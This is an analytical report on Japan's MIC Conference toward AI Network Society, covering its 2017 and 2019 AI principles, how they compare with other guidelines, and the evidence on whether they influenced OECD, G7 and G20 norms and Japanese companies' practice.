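# Influence and track record of Japan's Conference toward AI Network Society

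## What did the Conference publish, and how did it compare with other AI ethics guidelines of 2016–2019?

The Conference toward AI Network Society is an expert panel that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which is responsible for telecommunications, has convened since October 2016. The panel studies what it calls AI networking, the connection of AI systems to one another and to people over networks, and the social, economic, ethical and legal questions this raises. It wrote two sets of principles, one in July 2017 for AI developers and one in August 2019 for people and firms that use AI or offer it as a service. Both are soft law, so there is no legal penalty for ignoring them. In April 2024, MIC and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) replaced them with joint guidance for business.

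Between 2016 and 2019, companies, governments, professional societies and international organisations published dozens of lists of AI ethics guidelines, often under the same few headings. What the Japanese texts added therefore depends a good deal on their exact content and on what other bodies had already published.

### An informal panel

The Conference was MIC's third panel on the subject in two years. *Japan's Response to New Technologies*, by the law professor Kozuka (2018), traces it back to a study group that met from early 2015 and reported that June. The group had twelve members, including engineers, economists and people from industry, but no lawyers. The second panel had forty-seven members, including a few lawyers, and met from February to June 2016.

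That larger panel, not the Conference, drafted Japan's first principles for AI developers, listing eight in an interim report of April 2016. The minister, Sanae Takaichi, distributed the list at the G7 ICT ministers' meeting in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April. The Conference's terms of reference, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' (MIC) *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 開催要綱（改）*, record this sequence. MIC then reorganised the panel into the Conference, partly to develop the eight principles into a fuller draft for international discussion.

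The Conference began with thirty-four members and four advisors. The minutes of its first meeting, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 第１回 議事概要* (2016), record that Takaichi gave an opening speech, that executives of Microsoft Japan and IBM Japan stood in for absent members, and that METI, the data protection authority and several public research institutes sent observers. Wright (2023), in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, put the share of men in the group at 95 percent, based on a published list of participants.

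The Conference had little legal standing. Japanese ministries usually take important policies to statutory councils (*shingikai*), which answer formal questions from the minister, but the Conference is not one of these. Kozuka points out that it is not quite an ordinary study group under a ministry bureau either, because MIC's research institute, the Institute for Information and Communications Policy, runs it. This status let members write about self-driving cars and medicine, which fall under other ministries, and start from an ideal picture of a future "Wisdom Network Society" instead of a compromise among interested parties. However, it gave them no authority over the rest of the government. Other ministries set up their own panels on cars and medicine, and in April 2018 the Cabinet Office opened a study group on AI principles for the whole government. That group used the Conference's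 2017 text as material for discussion, and its work led to the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019.

The panel's name may partly reflect this rivalry. Wright interviewed three experts who had sat on the government's committees. One said that MIC introduced the phrase "AI network society" when three ministries were competing for control of AI, because stressing networks would put AI under MIC. Another, a member of the Conference, thought the phrase expressed a Japanese view of humans and machines as interdependent. The first explanation seems more likely, if only because Kozuka looked for cultural influence in the 2017 guidelines and found none, but it rests on one person's recollection.

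### From eight principles to nine

The Takamatsu principles filled a single slide, the *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline* from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC). The 2017 developer guidelines, dated 28 July, are longer, with five "basic philosophies", a set of definitions, nine principles and a commentary. *Towards AI Network Society*, by the MIC official Tsuchiya (2018), gives the wording of the nine principles. The two lists are condensed side by side below.

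| Principle | Takamatsu, April 2016 | Developer guidelines, July 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | (absent) | Pay attention to interconnectivity and interoperability |
| Transparency | Ensure the ability to explain and verify the system's behaviour | Pay attention to verifiable inputs and outputs and explainable judgments |
| Controllability | Ensure that humans can control the system | Pay attention to controllability |
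| Safety | Take care not to endanger life or body | Take care not to harm life, body or property through actuators or other devices |
| Security | Ensure robustness and dependability | Pay attention to security |
| Privacy | Take care not to infringe privacy | The same |
| Ethics | Respect human dignity and individual autonomy | The same |
| User assistance | Assist users and give them choices | The same |
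| Accountability | Accomplish accountability to stakeholders | Make efforts to fulfil accountability to stakeholders |

The obvious change is the new principle of collaboration, which the Conference put first. It is the most distinctive of the nine and the kind of principle one would expect from a telecommunications ministry, concerned more with machines than with people. Under it, developers should share information that helps systems work together, follow international standards, keep interfaces open and license essential patents fairly. They should also watch for risks that arise only when their system interacts with other developers' systems.

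The wording also softened, though less obviously. Developers were to "ensure" transparency, controllability and security in the 2016 text, but only to "pay attention" to them in the 2017 text. Both quotations come from official English translations, so the difference may not mean much, and the 2016 text was only a basis for discussion. But the softening is consistent with what a drafter told Wright. Computer scientists on the panel argued that humans would not be able to control AI in the future, legal scholars replied that they must, and the group settled on abstract language that both could accept.

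The commentary explains the principles in more detail than their one-line versions do. Under the transparency principle, developers should make it possible to check a system's inputs, its outputs, and the reasons for its judgments. Kozuka reads this as applying even to systems that keep learning after their developers have finished coding, so developers should still enable others to find out afterwards how such a system learned to do harm.

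For controllability, developers should verify and validate a system before release, testing both that it meets its specification and that it does what people need. They should also consider how to control it after release, through human supervision and countermeasures such as shutting it down or disconnecting it from the network.

Accountability in the 2017 text is mostly a duty to inform. Developers should give users information that helps them choose and use a system, explain its technical characteristics, and involve stakeholders through dialogue. Kozuka objects that accountability is more than explanation. If developers only have to explain, users might seem to take on all the risk because they were warned. He suggests that the drafters emphasized explanation because they did not want to prejudge anyone's legal liability.

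The principles of safety, security and privacy all come with advice to assess risks beforehand and to design in protection from the start. User assistance covers usable interfaces, timely choices and the needs of vulnerable people. In 2017, fairness is part of the commentary on ethics rather than a separate principle. Under that commentary, developers should take measures against discrimination arising from prejudice in training data.

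### Ten principles for users and service providers

The Conference published its *Draft AI Utilization Principles* on 17 July 2018, reasoning that guidance for developers was not enough because a system that keeps learning can change while in use. The final version, the utilization guidelines, followed on 9 August 2019. "Users" here includes companies that offer AI services, businesses and public bodies that use AI in their work, and consumers. Some of the principles also apply to those who supply data.

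The ten principles, as they stand in the Conference's *Overview of 2019 Report* (2019), are:

1. Proper utilization: use AI within a suitable scope, with a sensible division of roles between humans and machines.
2. Data quality: pay attention to the data from which a system learns.
3. Collaboration: attend to how systems work together, and to risks that networking may amplify.
4. Safety: avoid harm to life, body or property.
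5. Security: take reasonable protective measures.
6. Privacy: avoid infringing the privacy of users or others.
7. Human dignity and individual autonomy: respect both, and beware of AI that manipulates decisions or emotions.
8. Fairness: watch for bias in a system's judgments and avoid unfair discrimination.
9. Transparency: attend to verifiable inputs and outputs and explainable judgments.
10. Accountability: make efforts to fulfil it towards stakeholders.

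Proper utilization, data quality and fairness are new as headings. Controllability has gone, but much of its content survives under proper utilization, where the Conference asked when a human should decide whether to follow a machine's judgment. The 2018 draft offered criteria for this: whose rights are at stake, how reliable the system is compared with a person, how much time there is, and how capable the user is. (The same draft warned consumers not to confide secrets to a pet robot out of excessive sympathy for it.)

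One note in the 2019 overview considerably narrows the transparency principle, which does not mean disclosing algorithms, source code or training data. Another considerably widens accountability from its 2017 scope. Once it is clear who is responsible, appropriate measures for the person affected may include compensation "as needed" as well as an explanation.

The text is also more practical than its predecessor. The Conference sorted the points under each principle by phase of use, from building a system to running it, and worked through examples. For a camera system that estimates whether someone may commit a crime, its advice includes avoiding training images drawn only from particular regions and labels based on personal impression. In a chart of trade-offs, the Conference acknowledges that removing bias or adding explanations can reduce accuracy, and that keeping more logs can endanger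 privacy. The overview does not rank these aims, so companies still have to resolve the conflicts themselves.

### Was Japan early?

Wright dates official work on AI ethics in Japan to 2014 and calls this relatively early by international standards. However, the work that began in 2014 was by a learned society, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, not a ministry. The society set up an ethics committee after critics called a picture of a robot maid on the cover of its journal sexist, and the committee produced guidelines in 2017. Several of the same experts later sat on the Conference, but the society's start date is little evidence of when the government's work began.

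Comparing the documents themselves is a fairer test. Most of the dates before 2019 come from two surveys, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, and Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018), in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*. The 2019 entries come mainly from the Conference's own overview, but the one for the IT company NTT DATA comes from NTT DATA (2019).

| Date | Text |
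|---|---|
| 2011 | Principles of robotics, from a British public research funder |
| 2014 | Report on the ethics of robotics research, from a French research commission |
| 2015 | Ethics policy of the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines |
| **April 2016** | **Takamatsu principles** |
| Later in 2016 | Ten rules by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (June) |
| 2017 | Asilomar principles, from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit; guidelines of the Japanese Society for AI; version 2 of *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' association IEEE; principles of IBM (January) and DeepMind |
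| **28 July 2017** | **Developer guidelines** |
| 2018 | Principles of Google, OpenAI, SAP and Sony |
| **17 July 2018** | **Draft of the utilization principles** |
| 25 March 2019 | First full edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* |
| 29 March 2019 | Japan's Social Principles |
| 8 April 2019 | Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, from the European Commission's expert group |
| 22 May 2019 | OECD AI Principles, which 36 member countries and six partners adopted |
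| 29 May 2019 | NTT DATA's guidelines |
| 8–9 June 2019 | G20 AI Principles |
| **9 August 2019** | **Utilization guidelines** |

(Microsoft's own corporate principles are missing because the surveys disagree about them: Jobin and colleagues date them to 2017, Zeng and colleagues to 2018.)

The April 2016 list was early, though British, French and Icelandic research bodies had already published principles for intelligent machines. Those texts were addressed to researchers. Neither survey contains an earlier proposal by a national government for principles that states might share. The closest in time are two US government reports, also from 2016.

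The case that the Conference was early is weaker for its 2017 guidelines. Of the 27 texts that Zeng and colleagues collected, two date from 2016, thirteen from 2017 and twelve from 2018, so many other groups were publishing at about the same time. The Conference was still ahead of the other governmental bodies on their list, a committee of the British House of Lords and a European advisory group, both of which published in 2018. The final utilization guidelines came late, after the European, OECD and G20 texts, although the 2018 draft preceded all three.

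A member of the Conference told Wright that the panel had built its principles by combining existing ones, including those of the IEEE and the Future of Life Institute. This cannot fully explain where the principles came from, because eight of the nine headings in the developer guidelines were already on the Takamatsu slide, which predates the Institute's 2017 Asilomar principles. Borrowing may well explain parts of the commentary or of the later text for users. Whether Takamatsu in turn influenced the OECD is more a question of diplomacy than of dates.

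### The MIC texts in two surveys

Both surveys stop before the OECD adopted its principles, so they are histories of the wave and not guides to the field today.

Jobin and colleagues at ETH Zurich studied whether the world was converging on a common idea of ethical AI. There was no database of guidelines, so they built a corpus by hand. They found 27 documents through four web pages that linked to guidelines, 28 through Google searches, 17 by following references, and 12 by watching for new releases until 23 April 2019. Of these 84 documents, 88 percent came out after 2016. One researcher tagged the relevant passages, and two researchers then grouped the tags into eleven broad values.

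No value appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Documents that named the same values differed considerably on what those values meant, who had to follow them and how to put them into practice.

Four of the documents are Japanese, which puts Japan third among single countries, behind the United States (20) and the United Kingdom (14). The four are the Conference's 2017 guidelines, the learned society's guidelines, a report by a Cabinet Office advisory board, and Sony's principles. The Conference's 2018 draft is missing even though an English translation existed. The researchers read English, German, French, Italian and Greek but not Japanese, so the count includes only documents that Japanese bodies had translated, and perhaps not all of them.

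Compared with this corpus, the 2017 guidelines look fairly typical, except that they lack a separate principle of fairness, the second most common value, and include human dignity, which appears in only 13 of the 84 documents. The Conference added a fairness principle for users a year later. Jobin and colleagues cite the 2017 guidelines for the idea that dignity is preserved if developers respect it in the first place. Interoperability, the core of the collaboration principle, is not among the eleven values.

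Zeng and colleagues, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Peking University, used software to compare 27 lists of principles, leaving out older ones on robotics. They chose keywords for ten topics, such as privacy, safety and collaboration, and used a language model to add words of similar meaning. They then counted which topics each list mentioned. They concluded that no list was complete and that people should combine them.

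Two of the only four government texts in this sample, the 2017 guidelines and the 2018 draft, come from MIC. The study found that governments mention accountability significantly less than academics do. That may reveal little about governments in general, since half the government texts are from one ministry, and both MIC texts do have a principle of accountability. The method also has trouble with words that have several senses, as the researchers acknowledge. Their topic of collaboration includes "partnership" and "dialogue", which are things people do. A keyword count would put the Conference's principle of collaboration under the same topic, although that principle is mainly about machines exchanging data.

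### The Conference's own comparison in 2022

*Report 2022* (2022), published five years after the developer guidelines, compares the Conference's two texts with what others had written since. It also covers Japanese companies' principles. The foreign part of the review covered 67 documents from sixteen countries, the European Union, UNESCO and the World Health Organization. Forty came from governments and international organisations, ten from industry associations and similar bodies, and seventeen from global companies. MIC's survey picked countries that ranked in the top ten for AI readiness, publications, patents or researchers. Most of the documents were from August 2019 or later, so they show how the field changed after the Conference had finished writing.

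The review found 22 "values to be respected". Sixteen were already in the Conference's 2019 comparison table. The other six were new, and the Conference identified four of them as absent from the principles in its own texts: robustness, responsibility, traceability, and monitoring and auditing.

The size of this gap depends on how one classifies the terms. Robustness was part of the Takamatsu definition of security and remains in the 2017 commentary. The 2019 guidelines already include keeping logs of inputs and outputs, which is much of what traceability means in practice. The Conference acknowledged such overlaps in a footnote. Jobin and colleagues had treated responsibility and accountability as a single value, so the Japanese texts would not lack it under their coding. Monitoring and auditing seem to be the clearer omission, because they require someone to keep checking a system after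 its release, and the 2017 text suggests human supervision only in general terms.

The finding about accountability matters more because the same word covered different duties. The Conference wrote that in the Japanese guidelines it mainly means a responsibility to explain. Some foreign texts, such as the World Health Organization's guidance on AI in health, use it more broadly to include responding and providing relief when something goes wrong. This distinction is close to Kozuka's objection of four years earlier. It is also slightly at odds with the 2019 note on compensation, which suggests that the Conference had seen the broader meaning but had not made it central.

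Some members wanted to develop the new values, which they saw as guidance for systems already in operation. Others wanted as few principles as possible and more effort to get companies to build them into their management. One member proposed treating the developer guidelines as having served their purpose, now that the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO had their own frameworks, and rethinking the guidelines' title, structure and content.

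## Did its principles shape the OECD, G7 and G20 norms?

The Conference toward AI Network Society recorded that the member who proposed rethinking the developer guidelines in 2022 thought the guidelines had played their "historical role". It is less clear whether that role included shaping the OECD, G7 and G20 principles.

Japan could have influenced these norms in at least four ways: by getting governments to start discussing AI principles, steering the work to the OECD, keeping the result voluntary, or supplying some of the wording. The evidence for the first two is fairly good, although much of it concerns MIC's minister and officials rather than the Conference. The evidence is weak that Japan kept the result voluntary, and weaker that it supplied any of the wording.

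### Getting AI onto the G7's agenda

Two weeks before the Takamatsu meeting of April 2016, The Japan Times (2016) reported that Takaichi would present eight principles there and call for deeper discussions involving bodies such as the OECD. After the meeting's first day, the newspaper reported her saying that the other ministers generally supported further discussion.

The joint declaration of the G7 ministers (2016) mentions AI in only one paragraph, in a list with the Internet of Things, big data, 5G and robotics. The ministers promised to encourage research on these technologies and to take account of their wider effects on society, but they did not promise to write principles for AI.

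Takaichi went further at the closing press conference. In the transcript, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), she calls on the G7 to work with the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, on "AI development principles". The British, EU, Italian, American and German representatives spoke next. They praised the meeting and talked about internet access, data flows and technical standards, and none of them mentioned AI. (The EU's representative did say that he agreed with everything Takaichi had said.)

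The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) later described a firmer agreement. According to Tsuchiya's slides, the participating countries "agreed to her proposal". The Conference wrote in the preface to a draft of the 2017 developer guidelines that the G7 had agreed to continue discussions towards such guidelines with the OECD's help. The ministers may well have agreed to this at the meeting, but it is not in the declaration. On either account, they agreed to continue talking, not to adopt the eight principles.

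Better evidence comes from the G7 ICT and industry ministers' meeting in Turin in September 2017, two months after the Conference finished the developer guidelines. In an annex that Tsuchiya quotes, the ministers referred to "the debate initiated by the 2016 G7 ICT Ministerial in Takamatsu" and cited the Conference's work on the guidelines as an example of the exchanges that had followed. Such credit is partly courtesy, and the ministers did not endorse the Conference's principles. But the text came from all seven governments, so the claim that Japan put AI principles on the agenda holds up, at least for the G7.

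### Taking the work to the OECD

Japan had the OECD in mind from the start. In its slide for the Takamatsu meeting, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications proposed that an international guideline should refer to the OECD's existing privacy and security guidelines. The OECD attended the meeting as an observer.

By January 2017, the Conference's secretariat had a timetable that labelled the panel's draft as material for discussion at the OECD and elsewhere (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), *「AI開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けて整理した論点に関する意見募集について（報告）*, 2017). The secretariat also planned a forum with the OECD as co-host. This was probably "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies", the conference that the OECD held with MIC in Paris on 26 and 27 October 2017.

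The background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the Paris conference among the first steps towards the OECD's principles. The first event it lists is a 2016 forum on AI, held seven months after the Takamatsu meeting. This sequence fits the Japanese account, but the note does not mention Japan, either as the source of the idea or as a partner in the Paris conference.

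In May 2018, the OECD's digital policy committee decided to form an expert group to scope out principles. The group had more than 50 members and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee approved a draft in mid-March, and the OECD Council adopted it on 22 May.

Japan had two members in the group, Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo and Susumu Hirano of Chuo University, according to the OECD's list of participants. Kentaro Kotsuki, a director at the MIC institute that runs the Conference, contributed as an additional expert. The Conference's work could therefore reach the group through these participants. But a South Korean vice-minister chaired the group, and the other members included officials from about two dozen countries and people from Microsoft, IBM, DeepMind and OpenAI.

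An official on the OECD's own staff may have had more opportunity to shape the text. Nishigata, an MIC official, states in *Greetings from Hosting Government* that he worked at the OECD from 2017 to 2021 as an economist and policy analyst on AI, and took part in scoping and developing the principles. This closely links MIC to the drafting but does not show whether any particular idea came from Japan.

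The OECD has mostly credited the experts publicly as a group. The abstract of *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*, the OECD's paper on their deliberations, names no country. This is weak evidence for or against Japan's influence, since an international organisation would rarely single out one member in such a document.

Jerry Sheehan, who headed the OECD's science, technology and innovation work, was more forthcoming in March 2024. He told the magazine Japan SPOTLIGHT that the OECD's work on AI began in 2016 "with a good push from Japan", and that this got it started on the principles. The magazine is Japanese, but the interviewer had only asked for an overview of the OECD's work, so Sheehan volunteered the credit. His account is the best support from outside the Japanese government for the claim that Japan steered the work to the OECD.

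Japan's push may have affected the timing of the OECD's work on AI more than its outcome. The OECD might have taken up AI fairly soon anyway. It already had standards on related subjects, and by December 2018 Canada and France were planning an international panel on AI.

### The voluntary form

Takaichi proposed a "non-regulatory and non-binding" framework in 2016, according to Tsuchiya's slides. A year later, in the English preface to the developer guidelines, the Conference warned against treating the principles as a step towards regulation and put the word "NOT" in capitals. Wright quotes the preface in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*.

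The OECD's text is also voluntary, but OECD recommendations generally are. Sheehan said the organisation sets standards this way, without formal enforcement mechanisms. Its privacy guidelines, which Japan had presented as a model at Takamatsu, are also part of a recommendation. Once governments had chosen the OECD, a voluntary text was likely whatever Japan argued.

There is little evidence that Japan determined the non-binding form of the OECD principles, beyond the fact that it wanted that form, which the OECD normally uses. The case would be much stronger if another government had wanted binding rules and Japan had persuaded it otherwise, but neither MIC's accounts nor the OECD's background note mentions such a dispute. Japan certainly cared about keeping the principles non-binding, since its delegates later argued for soft law in the Council of Europe's committee on AI as well.

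### Nine principles beside five

For the wording, the 2017 developer guidelines are a good test, because the Conference published them more than a year before the OECD's experts first met. The table sets the OECD's five "values-based" principles beside them. The OECD wording is that of 2019. (A revision in 2023 changed only the definition of an AI system.)

| OECD AI Principles, 2019 | Closest match in the 2017 developer guidelines | New or different in the OECD text |
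|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | No principle, though one "basic philosophy" is a society in which everyone benefits from AI | Reducing inequalities; protecting the environment |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Ethics; privacy; part of controllability | Rule of law; democratic values; labour rights; fairness in the heading |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency; the duty to inform users, under accountability | Making people aware that they are dealing with AI; enabling them to challenge its decisions |
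| Robustness, security and safety | Safety; security; verifiable inputs and outputs, under transparency | Traceable data and decisions; continuous risk management |
| Accountability | Accountability | Answering for the system's proper functioning, not only informing stakeholders |
| (no principle) | Collaboration | Standards for interoperable AI, as a task for governments |
| (no principle) | User assistance | |

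Six of the nine Japanese principles have a clear counterpart in the OECD principles: transparency, safety, security, privacy, ethics and accountability. Controllability no longer has its own heading but appears as "capacity for human determination", which the OECD gives as an example of a safeguard. Collaboration and user assistance no longer appear as principles.

The six matches are weak evidence of borrowing, because these values were common in AI guidelines by 2019 and a group of 50 experts would probably have arrived at them without help. Collaboration is a better test because it was the Conference's own addition, so one would expect to see the Conference's influence there. *AIガイドライン比較表*, an August 2019 comparison table from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, shows that the OECD passages closest to the collaboration principle are a general one on risk management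 and a recommendation that governments promote technical standards, and neither contains a request for developers to make their systems work together.

Principles with the same name can differ in content. Under the OECD's principle of accountability, those who develop or operate a system are responsible for its proper functioning and for respecting the other four principles. In the Japanese text, accountability is a duty to inform, which is closer to the OECD's principle of transparency.

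The Conference's draft principles for users, from July 2018, are a somewhat better match. They have a separate heading for fairness and apply to people who operate AI as well as those who build it, as the OECD principles do. They also came out two months before the experts' first meeting. But by then fairness was so common in other guidelines that the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

MIC followed the drafting closely. One cell of its comparison table contains a sentence on human rights that is missing from the adopted OECD text and ends with a phrase on labour rights in square brackets. The sentence looks like a leftover from a negotiating draft, which suggests that MIC had access to the drafts but does not show that it wrote any of the text.

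### Common sources

The similarities between the Japanese and OECD texts could also come from shared sources, without either text having influenced the other. One member told Wright that the Conference had borrowed from texts by the IEEE and the Future of Life Institute. The OECD could have drawn on the same texts directly, and the IEEE's managing director sat in the OECD's expert group.

The date of the Takamatsu slide rules out the Institute as the source of eight of the nine headings. It also rules out the IEEE, because MIC's comparison table dates the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* to December 2016. The same table lists no counterpart from either body for the ninth heading, collaboration.

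Japan's headings came first, so Japan did not copy them from these two texts. This supports the Conference's claim to originality more than its claim to influence, because it does not show that the OECD copied the headings from Japan.

Japan's developer guidelines and the OECD's AI recommendation also both draw on older OECD standards. As Kozuka describes, the commentary in the developer guidelines refers developers to the OECD's guidelines on security and privacy. The preamble to the OECD's AI recommendation cites the organization's own standards on the same two subjects. On privacy and security, then, the OECD influenced Japan before Japan could have influenced the OECD.

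### Who claims the credit

The Conference's boldest claim, made in its 2019 utilization guidelines, was that "Japan has led international discussions on the principles of AI" and that international consensus resulted. All three experts Wright interviewed agreed, saying that the Conference's two texts and the government-wide Social Principles had helped set the international agenda and had influenced the OECD in particular.

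Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) made a similar claim in *Results of the Meeting of the OECD Council at Ministerial Level* (2024), writing that the OECD began to study AI in response to Japan's recommendations at Takamatsu. The Conference's own 2022 report is more careful. Its introduction says active discussions took place "in conjunction with" the Takamatsu meeting and that the OECD and G20 principles followed, without claiming that these events led to the principles.

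Nearly all of these claims come from people with a stake in them. Wright's interviewees had sat on the committees that wrote the principles, and MIC was describing its own achievement. Kozuka found it unusual for the Japanese government to state openly that it wanted to lead a global discussion, and having done so, it had a reason to report success. (Wright suspects that the intended audience was largely at home.)

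The claims also run together texts that could have mattered with one that came too late, the final utilization guidelines.

METI credits the Social Principles instead. Their timing is also tight, because the government adopted them on 29 March 2019, two weeks after the OECD committee had approved its draft, but an earlier version had been public since 27 December 2018, while the OECD's experts were still at work. The Social Principles drew partly on the Conference's texts, so if METI is right, the Conference's role would have been indirect.

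Settling whether Japan influenced the wording would require the expert group's successive drafts and a record of who proposed each change. Without them, the fairest reading is that Japan helped start the OECD's work and took part in it, but that its influence on the text is unproven.

### From the G20 to the Hiroshima AI Process

The G20's principles add little evidence that the Conference's wording shaped international norms, because the G20 drew them from the OECD's recommendation. Japan held the G20 presidency in 2019, and the leaders welcomed the principles at the Osaka summit in June. This extended a text by mostly rich democracies to China, India and other governments outside the OECD. It is probably Japan's clearest contribution to the spread of the principles, but Japan made it through the G20 presidency rather than the Conference.

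Japan hosted the G7 again in 2023. The digital ministers discussed generative AI in April, and the leaders then asked them to set up the Hiroshima AI Process in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. On 1 December the ministers endorsed the resulting framework, which includes guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe the framework as the first policy package of its kind from the G7's leaders.

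In May 2024, Prime Minister Kishida announced a Friends Group for countries that support the process, which is also voluntary. Companies can report on how they apply the code, and the OECD published the first 20 reports on 22 April 2025, according to former MIC official Yoichi Iida in Digital Watch's panel transcript, *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025).

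The OECD and a few MIC officials link the Hiroshima process to Takamatsu. Sheehan said the OECD principles had been very influential in moving the process forward. Iida chaired both the OECD's digital policy committee and the G7 working group on the process, according to the title slide of Iida (2024). At the 2025 panel, he traced the history from Japan's 2016 proposal through the OECD principles to Hiroshima. Nishigata's slides present much the same history and include photographs from Takamatsu. Neither account mentions the Conference.

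## Did Japanese companies adopt the principles?

A Japanese company might adopt the Conference's principles merely by publishing a similar list of its own, or it might change how it builds and checks AI systems. The Conference deserves credit for either step only if the company took it because of the Conference.

Large Japanese companies have published similar lists of principles, and some describe real changes in how they work. But there is very little evidence that they did so because of the Conference. The link has been even harder to trace since 2024, when joint guidance from MIC and METI replaced the Conference's texts, because MIC now surveys companies mainly about that guidance.

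### Similar lists

In the domestic half of its 2022 review, the Conference compared its two texts with 22 sets of guidelines from Japanese companies and other organisations. Nearly all emphasised privacy, fairness, transparency, accountability and security, and the Conference found that they shared many concepts with its own texts. Like the foreign guidelines, the Japanese ones covered the four values the Conference had identified as missing from its own principles. The Conference acknowledged that only some Japanese businesses had published guidelines.

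As with the OECD's text, agreement on such common values is weak evidence of influence. *Initiatives for AI Ethics by JEITA Members*, published by the electronics industry association JEITA (2026), includes an entry on Microsoft, which first drafted its principles in 2016 and adopted them in 2018. Microsoft's headings cover all five values. A Japanese company could have taken them from Microsoft, the OECD or the Social Principles as easily as from the Conference.

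The Conference made a stronger claim in *Report 2021 (Overview)* (2021), which says that many AI developers and service providers had drawn up their own guidelines with reference to the Social Principles, the Conference's two texts and other documents. This is its most direct statement about its influence on companies, but the Conference did not say how many companies had done this or distinguish the influence of its own texts from that of the others.

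Companies' own descriptions give little evidence that they adopted the principles. The only government guidelines mentioned in JEITA's summaries for OKI, JVCKenwood, Sony, Toshiba, NEC, Microsoft and Panasonic are METI's, which NEC follows in running its AI governance. The summaries are short, so the other companies may well have used the MIC texts without mentioning them. NEC's choice makes sense because METI's guidelines covered how a company should organise its governance as well as which values it should respect.

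The publication dates also do not show whether companies adopted the Conference's principles. NTT DATA published its guidelines in May 2019, after the Conference's draft for users but before the final version. Panasonic followed in November 2019, by which time it could also draw on the Social Principles and the OECD AI Principles.

### From principles to practice

The 2022 review also covered cases in which AI had caused harm or drawn criticism, taken from 14 documents by governments and international organisations. The cases involved uses such as biometric identification, hiring, crime prediction and self-driving cars. The Conference compared them with its principles and found that the principles broadly covered the values at stake in many cases. It concluded that the problem was "one of effectiveness", meaning how to put the values into practice.

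Unsurprisingly, the principles covered the harms, since almost any harm from AI involves safety, privacy or fairness. The conclusion about practice is more informative because it is awkward for a panel that had spent years writing principles. But the cases came from several countries, so they show a weakness of AI principles in general more than a failing of Japanese companies.

The Conference began asking companies about their practice after finishing the utilization guidelines, and published interviews in its 2020, 2021 and 2022 reports. In the 2020 report, it noted that AI principles do not directly bring a company profits but can reassure its stakeholders. For the 2021 report, it heard from 23 companies, researchers and public bodies, including Sony, Hitachi, Google, several start-ups and the city of Aizuwakamatsu.

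Many of the businesses interviewed for that report had set up internal committees, checked for bias, or had a person confirm the AI's judgments. The Conference gave the label "particularly noteworthy" to a basic policy written by a company that uses AI but does not develop it, which suggests that such policies were still unusual even in this group.

The interviews from November 2021 to March 2022 produced more detailed accounts, which the Conference collected in its *Compilation of Case Studies for “Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Implementation of AI in Society”* (2022). SoftBank, for example, used AI to screen job applications from new graduates, but someone in the company had to confirm each rejection of an application or an interview. This fits the Conference's principle of proper utilization, but SoftBank might have added the check anyway to avoid losing good applicants.

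According to the Conference, NTT DATA described the risks of buying AI components from other companies. Because there were no common quality standards, it thought buyers had to test a product's accuracy in a trial on the actual task. A model or program might also contain a backdoor, so the company recommended checking the source code and the supplier's trustworthiness. It also wanted some form of public endorsement for widely used components.

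Fujitsu dealt with similar risks partly through contracts. Its contracts with data collectors included a warranty that the collector had the right to supply the data, and Fujitsu carried out audits where necessary. But Fujitsu said that the legal requirements for AI supply chains were mostly the same as for ordinary ones, which makes it less likely that the Conference's principles were the reason for these safeguards. The company was also developing tools to keep a system's accuracy from declining in use, a kind of monitoring that the Conference's principles barely covered.

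Panasonic is the closest example of a published list of principles leading to new procedures. It set up an internal AI ethics committee along with its 2019 principles. By 2026, according to JEITA, the committee was checking ethical risks at development sites and the company was promoting training for all employees. Neither JEITA nor the Conference's case study attributes these steps to the MIC texts.

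The Conference selected interviewees for their "advanced or ambitious" work and based the case studies on what they chose to present. It had no comparison group of companies that had not read the guidelines. The interviews therefore show what some capable companies were doing, but not what was typical or what the Conference had caused.

### One set of guidelines instead of three

By 2022, the Conference was considering whether to merge its two texts, because developing AI and using it had become harder to tell apart. METI had published separate guidelines with practical targets and examples for companies.

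The Conference discussed merging all three texts in June 2023. The minutes, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議（第 24 回） ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第 20 回） 合同会議 議事概要* (2023), record a member named Ochiai describing METI's text as a guide to how companies can check themselves. Ochiai thought the Conference had set out broadly which risks to address, without going far into practice. Takamura, an MIC official, thought the greatest benefit of merging was that the text could also cover how to assess and run AI systems. Takamura also warned that the version they hoped to finish that year would be rushed and that people would want to keep discussing it.

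MIC and METI jointly drafted the AI Guidelines for Business. According to their *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版） 概要* (2024), they gathered views through the Conference, METI's own expert panel and working groups under both. MIC reported that a public consultation in early 2024 drew 441 comments from 47 organisations and 3,506 from individuals. The organisations included Google, Fujitsu, publishers and artists' groups. The guidelines came out on 19 April 2024 and are still voluntary.

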